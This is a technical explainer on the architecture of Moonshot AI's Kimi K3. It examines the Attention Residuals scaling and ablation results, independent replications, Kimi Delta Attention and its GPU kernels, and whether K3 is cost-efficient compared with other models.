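Moonshot AI trained three versions of a mixture-of-experts model at each of five sizes. The three versions differed only in how they combined the outputs of their layers. The table gives each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen in training.

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Plain sum | Block version | Full version |
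|---|---|---|---|---|
| 194 million | 38.7 billion | 1.931 | 1.909 | 1.899 |
| 241 million | 45.4 billion | 1.895 | 1.875 | 1.874 |
| 296 million | 62.1 billion | 1.829 | 1.809 | 1.804 |
| 436 million | 87.9 billion | 1.766 | 1.746 | 1.737 |
| 528 million | 119.0 billion | 1.719 | 1.693 | 1.692 |

The researchers chose settings such as the learning rate to suit the plain model, which may have held the other two back slightly.

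They then fitted a curve to each version. For the plain model it is L = 1.891 × C^(−0.057), where L is the loss and C is the compute in petaflop/s-days. One such unit is a quadrillion operations per second for a whole day. At 5.6 units, the curves give 1.714 for the plain model and 1.692 for the block version. To get down to 1.692, the plain model would need

C = (1.891 / 1.692)^(1/0.057) ≈ 7.0

units, and 7.0 divided by 5.6 is 1.25.

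The difference in loss is small. A loss of 1.714 corresponds to a typical probability of 18.0 per cent for the correct next token, and 1.692 to 18.4 per cent. Even this small difference is equivalent to a lot of compute, because doubling the compute on the plain model's curve lowers the loss by only 4 per cent. Small errors in the loss therefore matter, but not enough to remove the gain. If the block version's loss were 0.002 higher, the plain model would need 1.23 times the compute to match it, and if it were 0.002 lower, 1.28 times.

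If a plain model needs 1.25 times as much compute, the new one saves 20 per cent, not 25, because it uses 100 units where the plain run uses 125. Adding the full 4 per cent slowdown raises the new run to 104 units and reduces the saving to about 17 per cent. The 100-day training run in the earlier example would then take about 83 days instead of 80.

So the saving depends on good engineering. If Attention Residuals slowed training to 80 per cent of its normal speed, they would save no time.

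Nobody has measured the saving at Kimi K3's size. The largest model in these runs had 528 million active parameters, about a two-hundredth of K3's 104 billion. The saving is also relative to a plain sum. A simplified form of mHC reached 1.694 at the largest size tested, practically the same as the block version's 1.693, so a developer that already uses mHC would gain little quality by switching, though its chips would move less data.

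### Which parts of the method matter

The researchers also changed one part of the method at a time in the model with 436 million active parameters.

| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.766 |
| Only the eight latest outputs and the starting list | 1.764 |
| One block for the whole model | 1.757 |
| Full version, but with fixed weights for all texts | 1.749 |
| Blocks of four sublayers | 1.746 |
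| Full version | 1.737 |
| Full version, with queries calculated from the text | 1.731 |

The most surprising result is that the version with fixed weights achieved 0.017 of the full method's 0.029 improvement. More than half of the gain therefore comes from learning weights at all, though the researchers stress that the weights should depend on the text. They point out that DenseFormer, an earlier method with fixed weights, did no better than a plain sum, but it must have failed for some reason other than its fixed weights.

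Nearly a third of the gain remains with just one block. In that version, a sublayer can only decide how much of the token's starting list to use and how much of everything added since. Access to distant layers clearly matters, since using only the eight latest outputs and the starting list hardly helped. (Jianlin Su recalled that a limited window did worse than ordinary connections. Here it did very slightly better, but a difference of 0.002 means little.)

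Queries calculated from the text gave the lowest loss, but Moonshot AI rejected them because they add a large table of parameters to every sublayer and would slow the model down. The chip would have to wait for each query, which would rule out the two-phase calculation.

In another experiment, the researchers tried 25 combinations of depth, width and number of attention heads, all with the same compute. Attention Residuals had lower loss than the plain model in every case, by 0.019 to 0.063. Its best shape was also deeper and narrower than the plain model's, as one would expect if the method makes extra layers more useful. However, deeper models take longer to answer because their layers must run one after another.

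### The paired 48-billion-parameter models

For the largest test, Moonshot AI trained two models with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 1.4 trillion tokens each. They had the same design, data and training recipe, except that one used Block Attention Residuals, with its 54 sublayers grouped into nine blocks of six. The table shows both models' scores as percentages.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Plain sum | Attention Residuals |
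|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Questions in 57 subjects | 73.5 | 74.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 36.9 | 44.4 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 76.3 | 78.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 64.6 | 65.7 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 83.2 | 83.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 69.9 | 71.8 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 81.7 | 82.4 |
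| MGSM | School mathematics in several languages | 64.9 | 66.1 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 53.5 | 57.1 |
| CMath | School mathematics in Chinese | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 59.1 | 62.2 |
| MBPP | Basic Python programs | 72.0 | 73.9 |
| CMMLU | Questions in many subjects, in Chinese | 82.0 | 82.9 |
| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions | 79.6 | 82.5 |

The model with Attention Residuals did better on 14 of the 15 benchmarks and tied on MMLU-Pro, so the claim in the abstract of *Attention Residuals* that performance improved on every task is slightly wrong. The median gain was 1.2 points.

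The biggest gain, 7.5 points on GPQA-Diamond, is also one of the least certain. That benchmark has only 198 questions, so the gain amounts to 15 more correct answers. On HumanEval, the gain is five more correct programs out of 164. Chance could easily produce differences this small. The smaller gain on MMLU is more certain because that test has about 14,000 questions.

The researchers suggest that reasoning benefits most because later layers can retrieve earlier results and build on them. The 3.6-point gain on MATH, which has thousands of problems, supports this better than the GPQA-Diamond result does. Still, they trained only one model of each kind, and a second pair might show a somewhat different pattern.

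### Outside tests that found a gain

Most outside tests come from researchers who propose a better version of Attention Residuals and train the original for comparison, so they have little reason to exaggerate how well the original works.

*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026), by Qin, Zhang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the social media company Xiaohongshu and elsewhere, reports the largest independent test of the method and the best independent evidence for it so far. The team trained mixture-of-experts models with 18 and 28 billion parameters. At 18 billion, the plain model finished with a training loss of 1.799, mHC with 1.776 and Attention Residuals with 1.769. In separate scaling runs, a plain model needed 1.35 times as much compute as one with Attention Residuals, a larger advantage than the 1.25 Moonshot AI reported. Both figures leave out any slowdown.

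*Dual Attention Residuals* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from China Telecom's AI institute TeleAI, compared the block version with the plain sum in models with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters and in a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion. The block version had a lower loss at every size, though the difference was only 0.005 at 0.1 billion. At 7 billion, the loss was 2.785 with the block version and 2.814 with the plain sum.

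The 7-billion-parameter model also trained about 9 per cent more slowly. Based on the slope of Moonshot AI's curve, its lower loss is equivalent to using about 1.2 times the compute, but the slower training reduces that advantage to about 1.09 times. This is a rough estimate because the slope comes from different models. Yu and colleagues say they had not fully optimised their kernels.

Jonathan Su (2026), an independent researcher and not Jianlin Su of Moonshot AI, tested the method on a smaller scale in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*. He trained 0.5-billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens each. The plain model's loss was 2.997, and all four standard forms of Attention Residuals had lower losses. He trained the eight-block form three times from different random starting points. Its loss averaged 2.973 with a standard deviation of about 0.001, so the improvement is unlikely to be due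 to a lucky run.

Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, found larger gains in models with 100 million, 350 million and 1 billion parameters. At the largest size, the loss fell from 2.894 to 2.759. But they trained that model on only about 660 million tokens, less than one per parameter, so the result may not hold in a full training run.

### Tests in which the method did worse

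The worst result comes from *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a Tencent study that tested 19 changes to the transformer using the same training recipe. Its 1.2-billion-parameter model averaged 48.3 per cent across 12 benchmarks with a plain sum and 42.2 per cent with Attention Residuals. At 3 billion parameters, the scores were 49.9 and 43.2 per cent. The plain 1.2-billion-parameter model's average varied by only about 0.2 points between runs, so random variation does not explain the drop.

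Zhao and colleagues started the queries at small random values instead of zeros, which probably did little harm. They also divided each score by the square root of the list's length, which the original method does not do. With random values that have a standard deviation of 0.02, the first scores would therefore typically differ by only about 0.02, and the weights would start within a few per cent of each other.

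Weak or slow-moving queries also seem unlikely to have caused such a failure, since a model whose weights stay equal behaves like an ordinary one, and the Tencent model's loss was 13 per cent higher than the ordinary model's. Training may have moved the weights in a very harmful direction, but it seems more likely that the Tencent version differed from Moonshot AI's in some other way. Zhao and colleagues mention that their shared code forced them to simplify hyper-connections, the method on which mHC is based, although they report no such compromise for Attention Residuals.

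They suggest that the method may help only in much larger models, but Yu's team and Jonathan Su found gains in models with 1 billion parameters or fewer.

The other negative results come from the team that found the large gains described above. In an earlier paper, *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026), Luo, Cai and Hu reported that the method helped a model with 220 million parameters but hurt models with 1 billion and 7.6 billion. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. At 7.6 billion parameters, perplexity was 17.4 with a plain sum and 18.6 with the method.

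Their explanation wrongly assumes that Attention Residuals choose among running totals. The full version of Moonshot AI's method uses the separate outputs, and the block version uses sums that start again from zero. Using running totals would be a serious flaw, because neighbouring totals overlap so heavily that the model could not tell them apart and would end up averaging them.

One experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests that they tested something other than Moonshot AI's method. When they replaced the plain sums in a trained model with their version of Attention Residuals, the loss jumped from 2.8 to nearly 4 before any further training. With Moonshot AI's method and queries of zero, the predictions should not have changed. Luo and colleagues attribute the jump to averaging the running totals, which Moonshot AI's method avoids.

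In their later paper, Luo and colleagues describe the method correctly, and it improved a 1-billion-parameter model of the same shape. But when they repeated the comparison on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages, the method raised the loss by 0.038 at 350 million parameters and by 0.105 at 1 billion. They conclude that the original method does not work reliably on all kinds of data.

The data are probably not the cause, since Yu and colleagues found gains on FineWeb-Edu at every size. But Yu's team trained for much longer, using 50 billion tokens at 1 billion parameters, many times what Luo's team used in its main runs. Luo's team also started the queries at random values for the web comparison, before switching to zeros for the main experiments. Unlike Tencent, it did not divide the scores. If the random values had the common standard deviation of 0.02, the first scores in its largest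 model would typically differ by about 0.7, enough to give one output twice the weight of another by chance.

None of the negative results comes from a clean test of the published method, but they show that it is easy to implement incorrectly.

### What the later versions try to fix

Researchers have identified several weaknesses in the original design. One is that each sublayer has a single query, so all the numbers in an output get the same weight. A sublayer might do better to take some numbers from an early layer and others from a late one. Multi-Head Attention Residuals splits each output into parts and gives each part its own weights.

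Moonshot AI had already tried this with 16 parts and found that it made the block version worse, with a loss of 1.752 instead of 1.746. In their main experiments, Luo and colleagues also found that 16 parts were worse than one, but that eight were better. The improvement from using eight was tiny at two of the three model sizes (0.001 at 100 million parameters and 0.006 at 1 billion) and 0.028 at the third, 350 million.

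Qin and colleagues argue that splitting the list damages it because its numbers belong together. Their multi-stream version makes four complete copies of each output and gives each copy its own query. One copy stays unchanged, while the other three mix in outputs for nearby earlier tokens, over windows of 4, 8 and 12 tokens. The multi-stream version adds only about 0.5 per cent to the arithmetic in training, and they put its compute advantage over a plain sum at 1.58 times.

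Another possible weakness is that the same output both sets its own weight and supplies the content. Dual Attention Residuals keep two sets of running information and use each to set the weights for the other. This lowered the loss considerably at 7 billion parameters, but training was 17.5 per cent slower than with a plain sum.

Jonathan Su separates the two roles with less overhead by calculating the score from only some of the numbers in each output. He notes that Kimi K3 uses lists of 7,168 numbers to choose among at most nine sources, which seems excessive. In K3's published parameters, he found that the learned queries effectively used only about 8 per cent of that width. His own models did better and trained faster when they scored each output by the last quarter of its numbers. At 1 and 4 billion parameters, he compared this only with standard Attention Residuals, so those runs don't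 measure how much either method improves on a plain sum.

Delta Attention Residuals add the weighted average to the ordinary running total instead of replacing it. The criticism that led to this design was mistaken, but the design is useful because developers can add it to a finished model without disturbing what the model has learned. Luo and colleagues combined it with their multi-head version and trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model on another 10 billion tokens. The model scored 50.2 per cent on GSM8K and 34.6 per cent on GPQA, compared with 47.0 and 31.5 per cent after the same training without the change. Scores on four other benchmarks barely differed.

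| Version | Source | Model size and measure | Original | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Stream | Qin and colleagues | 18 billion parameters, training loss | 1.769 | 1.750 |
| Dual | Yu and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, loss | 2.785 | 2.739 |
| Low-Rank | Su | 4 billion parameters, loss | 2.738 | 2.706 |
| Multi-Head | Luo and colleagues | 1 billion parameters, loss | 2.759 | 2.754 |
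| Delta | Luo and colleagues | 7.6 billion parameters, perplexity | 18.58 | 16.00 |

The rows are not comparable because the teams used different data and training lengths. The Delta row also does not reliably compare the new version with the original, for the reasons given above, though the new version did beat a plain sum, which scored 17.43. The multi-stream version has the strongest support because its designers tested it on the largest models and found gains on all 12 of their benchmarks at both 18 and 28 billion parameters. All five results come from the people who designed the new versions. The improvements may overlap, so a developer could not expect to add them together.

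## Kimi Delta Attention, faster GPU code and the cost of Kimi K3

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) is the other main change in Kimi K3's design, and it makes long texts cheaper to process. Chen helped to speed up the GPU kernels for KDA but did not invent it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, introduced the method on 30 October 2025, just before he joined Moonshot AI. Yu Zhang is the first of the paper's 59 authors. (Three authors share Chen's surname, but he is not one of them.)

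### Why long texts are expensive

In the "river bank" example, the token "bank" took information from "river" by giving it a large weight in an average. To compute such an average, an attention layer makes three lists of numbers from each token, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far to get scores, turns the scores into weights, and uses the weights to average the values.

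The model has to keep the key and value for "river" because it might need them to process any later token. Each new token adds its own key and value to this store and has to be compared with every key in it, so the thousandth token takes a thousand comparisons. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the total number of comparisons.

*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a walk-through of Moonshot AI's technical report and code, gives the numbers needed to work out how large the store could get. K3 has 93 layers, and each attention layer has 96 heads, which are separate copies of the attention calculation. With ordinary attention, each layer would store 49,152 bytes per token, so the whole model would need about 4.6 terabytes for a million-token text, roughly three times the size of K3's parameter file.

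DeepSeek had already reduced this storage with multi-head latent attention (MLA), which keeps one compressed list per token and rebuilds the keys and values from it. MLA would need 1,152 bytes per token in each K3 layer, about 43 times less. But the storage would still grow with the text, reaching 107 gigabytes at a million tokens if every layer used MLA.

### A memory that corrects itself

Linear attention, an older alternative, skips the step that turns scores into weights adding up to one, so the model can do the sum in a different order. It multiplies each key and value to make a table, adds that table to a running total and discards the key and value. Multiplying a query by the total gives the same answer as comparing it with every key. In K3 each head's table has 128 rows and 128 columns, whether the text has ten tokens or a million.

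Plain linear attention is limited because it only adds to its memory. Suppose a meeting is in room 4 at the start of a text and later moves to room 10. If the memory holds a single number for the room, it now contains 14 instead of 10.

DeltaNet, the subject of Chen's first blog post, corrects the memory instead. It compares the new value with what the memory already holds and adds part of the difference:

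new memory = old memory + β × (new value − old memory)

The step β is between 0 and 1. With a memory of 4, a new value of 10 and a step of 0.5, the result is 4 + 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 7. A step of 1 would replace the 4 with 10, and a step of 0 would leave it unchanged. The model calculates the step from each token, so it can learn when to make large corrections.

DeltaNet keeps old information until a similar key overwrites it, even if the text has moved on to another subject. A later version, Gated DeltaNet, therefore multiplies the whole table by a number between 0 and 1 at each token, so that everything in it fades at the same rate. KDA gives each of the 128 rows its own rate. The update formula in *Kimi Linear* is

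Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

where Sₜ₋₁ is the table before token t, kₜ and vₜ are the token's key and value, and αₜ is the list of 128 rates. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a table unchanged when multiplied by it, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The formula combines three steps:

1. Multiply each row of the table by its own rate.
2. Read what the faded table holds for the new key, and subtract that from the new value.
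3. Multiply the difference by β and add it to the rows that the key points to.

KDA can keep a useful row intact while clearing out another, because each row has its own rate. For example, a table might have two rows and one column, holding 4 and 6. The new key is (1, 0), which points only to the first row, the new value is 10 and the step is 0.5. If KDA's rates are 1 and 0.5, the first row stays at 4 and the second fades to 3. The correction then raises the first to 7. Gated DeltaNet has to use one rate for both rows. If that rate is 0.75, they fade to 3 and 4.5, and the correction raises the first to 6.5.

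Moonshot AI's researchers tested this on three small tasks, such as repeating a sequence backwards, and KDA matched or beat Gated DeltaNet at every length. Another developer compared the two in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters before choosing KDA for its own model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02, roughly the same drop Moonshot AI found with Block Attention Residuals, and raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points.

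### Why a quarter of the layers still store everything

A table of fixed size can hold only a limited number of separate facts. Writing with one key leaves another key's entry unchanged only if the two keys are at right angles, like (1, 0) and (0, 1). A table with 128 rows has room for at most 128 keys that are all at right angles to one another.

Writing a value under one key can corrupt the values stored under keys that overlap with it. Suppose the two-row table holds 7 and 3, and the model writes the value 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8), with a step of 1 and no fading. The table returns 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 3 = 6.6 for that key, so the difference is 3.4. Adding 3.4 times the key raises the rows to 9.04 and 5.72. The new key now returns 10, but the old key (1, 0) returns 9.04 instead of 7.

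Wenhui Chen, Jianlin Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, found that a small model with only a fixed-size memory failed at exact retrieval 99.4 per cent of the time. Adding one full-attention layer reduced the error rate to zero. They note that the model with the extra layer also had more memory, so the test does not show that full attention makes better use of the same amount of memory.

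Moonshot AI therefore combines three KDA layers with each MLA layer. Only one layer in four has a store that grows, so the total growing store is 75 per cent smaller than if every layer used MLA. *Kimi Linear* compares several ratios in a small 16-layer model. The table gives the perplexity for each ratio, where lower is better.

| KDA layers per full-attention layer | Perplexity on training text | Perplexity on separate test text |
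|---|---|---|
| None (full attention only) | 9.45 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 9.29 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 9.23 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 9.23 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 9.34 | 5.82 |

Ratios of one and three performed almost equally well on the test text, so the main reason to prefer three is that it needs less memory. More surprisingly, full attention alone did worse than a ratio of seven. But the researchers trained these models on texts of at most 4,096 tokens, so the table cannot show how well each ratio preserves details over a very long text.

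K3 has 69 KDA layers and 24 MLA layers, including an extra MLA layer that Moonshot AI added at the end. At a million tokens, its growing store takes up about 28 gigabytes, 74 per cent less than the 107 it would need with MLA alone. The KDA tables and some smaller stores add a fixed 232 megabytes per conversation, so K3 needs slightly more memory than it would with MLA alone for texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens. MLA reduces the growing store 43-fold and KDA reduces it a further fourfold, so most of K3's advantage over ordinary attention comes from MLA, which is DeepSeek's method.

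*Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Kimbo Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) explains why the saving is even smaller in practice. When a user adds a message to a long conversation, the server tries to reuse its work on the earlier text. Stored keys and values make this easy, but a KDA table changes with every token, so the server has to save copies of it along the way. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, saves one every 32,000 tokens and another at the end of each prompt.

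At the precision vLLM uses, each copy takes about 450 megabytes, or 14 kilobytes per token. The MLA layers take another 28 kilobytes per token. A model with only MLA would need 107 kilobytes per token, so the saving on a long conversation is about 60 per cent, and lower if there are many prompts.

### Measured speed and quality

In its main test, *Kimi Linear* compares a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, with one that uses MLA in every layer. Both models were trained in the same way on 1.4 trillion tokens.

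The two models ran at similar speeds on texts of about 4,000 tokens. The KDA model scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, the best result in the comparison. With 128,000 tokens, it ran 3.98 times as fast as the MLA model and scored 84.3 on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, according to the code page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear*. At a million tokens, it produced a new token every 1.84 milliseconds, 6.3 times as fast.

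The last figure partly reflects how many conversations a chip can handle at once. When each conversation requires less stored data, the chip can handle more of them, which raises its total output. Someone who asks a short question would notice little difference.

Moonshot AI ran these tests itself, on a model with about a thirty-fifth of K3's active parameters. For K3, the walk-through reports a score of 90.4 on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, when the model kept up to a million tokens of its work in view, and 91.2 when it shortened its notes after 300,000 tokens. The much longer text therefore hardly hurt its score. But *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) points out that Moonshot AI reported only benchmark scores at this length. It did not measure whether K3 uses the beginning, middle and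 end of a text equally well, and a model that scores well on BrowseComp can still miss a detail in the middle of a contract.

### What a faster kernel changes

KDA's formula saves memory, but a simple program for it would run very slowly on a GPU. The program would update the table one token at a time, so a prompt of a million tokens would take a million consecutive steps. Each step would also be too small for the chip's tensor cores, the circuits that multiply tables of numbers. On an Nvidia H100, the tensor cores do about 990 trillion operations per second, compared with about 67 trillion for the general-purpose circuits.

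A better kernel processes several tokens together without changing the answer. Take the memory of 4 again, with a step of 0.5, and suppose the values 10 and then 2 arrive. Processing them one at a time moves the memory from 4 to 7 and then to 4.5. The kernel can instead calculate in advance that the final memory will be a quarter of the old memory, plus a quarter of the first value and half of the second. That gives 1 + 2.5 + 1 = 4.5, with only one update to the memory.

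FlashKDA, Moonshot AI's published kernel, does this for 16 tokens at a time, which cuts a million steps to 62,500. It also splits the job into two parts. One prepares all the groups in parallel, and the other updates the table one group at a time. The split alone made the program at least 15 per cent faster than an earlier version that did both parts together.

Sometimes the engineers also change the formula to suit the chip. In the original KDA, a row could fade almost to nothing in one step. Calculating a group of tokens together involves dividing by the combined fading, which can be so close to zero that the result is too large for the chip's number format. In K3, a row can lose at most about 99.3 per cent of its contents at each token, which keeps the numbers within range and lets the tensor cores do all the calculations within a group. Unlike a new kernel, this limit changes what the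 model calculates, so Moonshot AI had to build the limit into K3's design before training.

*FlashKDA* (Yutian Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that the kernel's output exactly matches that of a simple reference program. Aesop Academy (2026) reports that, in Moonshot AI's measurements on Nvidia's H20 chip, FlashKDA processes prompts 1.72 to 2.22 times as fast as the version in Flash Linear Attention, the open-source project that Yu Zhang maintains. Aesop Academy also writes that Kimi K2.6 uses KDA. This is probably a mistake, since Rizwan and colleagues describe K3's trillion-parameter predecessor as using full attention in every layer.

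Doubling a kernel's speed shortens only the time spent running that kernel. If KDA took a fifth of the time needed to process a prompt, doubling its speed would shorten the total by a tenth. The feed-forward calculations, the MLA layers and the traffic between chips would take as long as before.

### Chen's part in the kernels

No published figure shows how much Chen himself sped up KDA. FlashKDA came out in April 2026, while he worked at Moonshot AI, but its four listed authors do not include him.

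He and Zhang may have put their improvements into Flash Linear Attention. If so, FlashKDA's speed-up is measured against code that already included Chen's work, and can't be used to judge how much he contributed. He may also have worked on kernels that Moonshot AI has kept private. According to the walk-through, the private kernels include those that calculate corrections during training and those that run when the model writes its answer.

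MoMoE, which Nathan Chen worked on at Tilde Research, dealt with a different memory shortage. During training, each expert in a mixture-of-experts model produces intermediate results that the program needs again when it calculates corrections to the model. K3 illustrates how much memory these results can take, although nobody has reported that Moonshot AI used MoMoE. Kimbo Chen and colleagues write that K3's experts work internally with lists of 3,072 numbers. Keeping one list for each of the 16 chosen experts, at two bytes per number, would take 98 kilobytes per token in each layer, or about 9 terabytes for a million tokens across 92 layers.

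A memory-saving kernel can discard some of these results and recalculate them later, or combine several steps to avoid storing them. The chips then have room to train on more text at once. China Newsweek does not report how much memory MoMoE saved. Other engineers have since written faster kernels and compared them with MoMoE as one of the leading programs, which suggests that it was more than an intern's exercise.

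### What Moonshot AI changed in Kimi K3

The table compares K3 with its predecessor, using figures from *Kimi K2* (2025) and the K3 walk-through.

| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters | 32 billion | 104 billion |
| Experts to choose from in each layer | 384 | 896 |
| Experts chosen for each token | 8 | 16 |
| Numbers sent to each chosen expert | 7,168 | 3,584 |
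| Attention | Full attention in every layer | KDA in 69 of 93 layers |
| How sublayers' outputs are combined | Plain sum | Attention Residuals |

K3 uses twice as many experts per token but sends each one half as many numbers, so the chips still exchange 57,344 numbers per token in each layer.

Another problem with having 896 experts is that the router may send most tokens to only a few of them. The other experts then learn little, and the other chips have to wait for the ones that hold the busiest experts. K3 uses the router's scores on each batch of text to calculate how much to raise or lower each expert's score for the next batch, so that every expert gets about the same number of tokens. Kimbo Chen and colleagues credit this method to Jianlin Su, who also had the original idea for Attention Residuals.

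Moonshot AI's technical report attributes the 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over K2 to the combination of KDA, Attention Residuals, the new expert design and better data and training recipes, and does not give a separate figure for each. The gain means that K3's design and training methods reach the same loss as K2's with 40% of the training compute.

Moonshot AI used its efficiency gains to make K3 a much better model than K2, and probably spent more on it as well. K3 has 3.25 times as many active parameters, so training it on K2's 15.5 trillion tokens would have taken about 3.25 times as much compute.

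### Whether Kimi K3 is "cost-efficient"

Press reports have described K3 as matching American models at a fraction of the cost. The cost could mean what Moonshot AI spent on training, what it spends to run the model, or what customers pay, and only the last of these is public.

In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026), an economist at Italy's central bank, compares K3 with R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. Taboga found that K3's release came with no comparable claim of unusually cheap training. DeepSeek had put the computing cost of training R1's base model at $5.6 million, and a later account added about $0.3 million for R1's reinforcement learning. Outside estimates for earlier American models ran from $79 million to $192 million. Journalists may have applied R1's story of cheap training to K3 because both are Chinese models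 with open weights.

Moonshot AI's figure of 2.5 times compares K3 with K2, so it does not show how K3 compares with American models. A company can become much more efficient in a year and still spend more than its rivals.

K3 is also expensive to run compared with other open-weight models. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* notes that K3 uses more than twice as many active parameters as DeepSeek V4 Pro, 104 billion against 49 billion. Moonshot AI recommends running it on at least 64 connected chips. Smaller systems can work, but Kimbo Chen and colleagues found that a single server with Nvidia's B300 chips had room for only about 3.25 million tokens of stored text after loading the model. With more than eight coding sessions at once, the server repeatedly discarded stored text and had to process it again.

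KDA makes long texts much cheaper to process than they would be with the same enormous model without it. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) credits it with making a million tokens affordable. This saving doesn't show whether K3 costs less to run than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, whose developers do not publish the details needed for a comparison.

Taboga's table, shortened here, gives the price per million tokens and the total cost of running a large set of tests compiled by Artificial Analysis.

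| Model | Input | Output | Cost of all tests | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 | 68.7 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 32.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 | 176.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 | 52.0 |

K3's price per token is 30 per cent of Fable 5's, so "a fraction of the cost" is fair if it means the price of that one model. K3's price is 60 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's for input and 50 per cent for output. But K3 writes long answers, and it used about 130 million output tokens on the tests, while the median for other models was about 63 million. At $15 per million, those tokens account for $1,950 of the $2,437 it cost to run the tests with K3. The full set of tests therefore cost only 29 per cent less with K3 than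 with Sol, and K3 was less than half as fast.

Taboga concludes that Moonshot AI did not offer K3 as a discount product. GLM-5.2 and Grok 4.5 were somewhat weaker but cost less than a third as much to test, which supports this conclusion. R1, by contrast, cost $0.55 for input and $2.19 for output when OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview. Investors also seem to have noticed the difference. Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent after R1, when people worried that AI would need fewer chips, but only 4.6 per cent after K3. Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, had the steepest fall in Taboga's comparison after K3's release, at 35 per cent. Other news affected shares in both periods, so the two releases may not have caused all of these falls.

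Regular users can pay much less than the list price, because Moonshot AI charges only $0.30 per million input tokens for text its servers have already processed. The company says more than 90 per cent of input in coding work qualifies for this price. In the coding sessions that Kimbo Chen and colleagues used for testing, a typical step had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. If 90 per cent of the input qualifies, that step costs about 9 cents instead of 43. American developers also discount repeated text, so this does not make K3 five times cheaper than its rivals.

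Moonshot AI says that KDA, combined with this reuse of earlier work, allows it to charge a competitive price. That may well be true, but we can't infer K3's cost from its price, because the company could be selling it at a loss to win customers or making a large profit. Taboga reports that Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers after the release because it could not meet demand, and a company in that position has little reason to cut prices.

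Because the weights are public, competition among other hosts could eventually show what K3 costs to run. On 30 July, every company offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, charged at least $3 and $15. If K3 cost far less than that to run, one of them could have won customers by charging less. But the weights had been available for only three days, so the lack of lower prices is weak evidence that the cost is close to the price.

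### How much of the saving is due to methods Chen worked on

Attention Residuals is the only method Chen worked on with a published estimate of its compute savings, about 17 per cent in training after allowing for the slowdown. Moonshot AI's training bill is not publicly known, so outsiders cannot calculate how much money this saved.

The method does little to reduce the cost of running K3. It slightly slows the model down, though it could save money if Moonshot AI used it to get the same quality from a smaller model. The savings on long texts come from KDA and MLA, which other people invented. Chen's kernel work made KDA cheaper to use, but nobody has published by how much.

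The public evidence connects Chen with a moderate saving in training K3 and an unknown saving in running it. It does not connect him with K3's low price relative to Fable 5, because Moonshot AI has not disclosed its running costs or profit margin. Moonshot AI also says that an early version of K3 itself did most of the team's kernel optimisation in the late stages of development.

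## How Discovery Loop's automated research is meant to work

Discovery Loop, where Chen now works, wants AI agents to take over kernel optimisation and other parts of research. The company is starting with machine learning and plans to move on to other sciences. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a code editor, and work through many steps without a person directing each one. The company has described its plan in some detail but has not published any results that outsiders could check.

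### The founders and the money

At Google, two of the four founders, Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, wrote MapReduce, software that splits one calculation among thousands of computers. The newsletter The AI Corner also lists Ghemawat as a co-creator of the Google File System, which spreads stored data over many machines. Quoc Le helped develop neural architecture search, in which a program tries many model designs and keeps the best. Oriol Vinyals was a technical co-lead of Gemini, Google's main family of models.

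Dean and Le also co-wrote a 2017 paper on mixture of experts, the design that lets K3 use less than 4 per cent of its parameters for each token. Dean recalled in a talk on 7 August that it had made training almost ten times as efficient, according to 虎嗅网's *Jeff Dean离开Google后首亮相* (2026). He said a gain of that size usually means an idea will change the direction of a field. Attention Residuals offers a gain of about 1.25 times, so a company would need about ten independent improvements like it to match one like mixture of experts.

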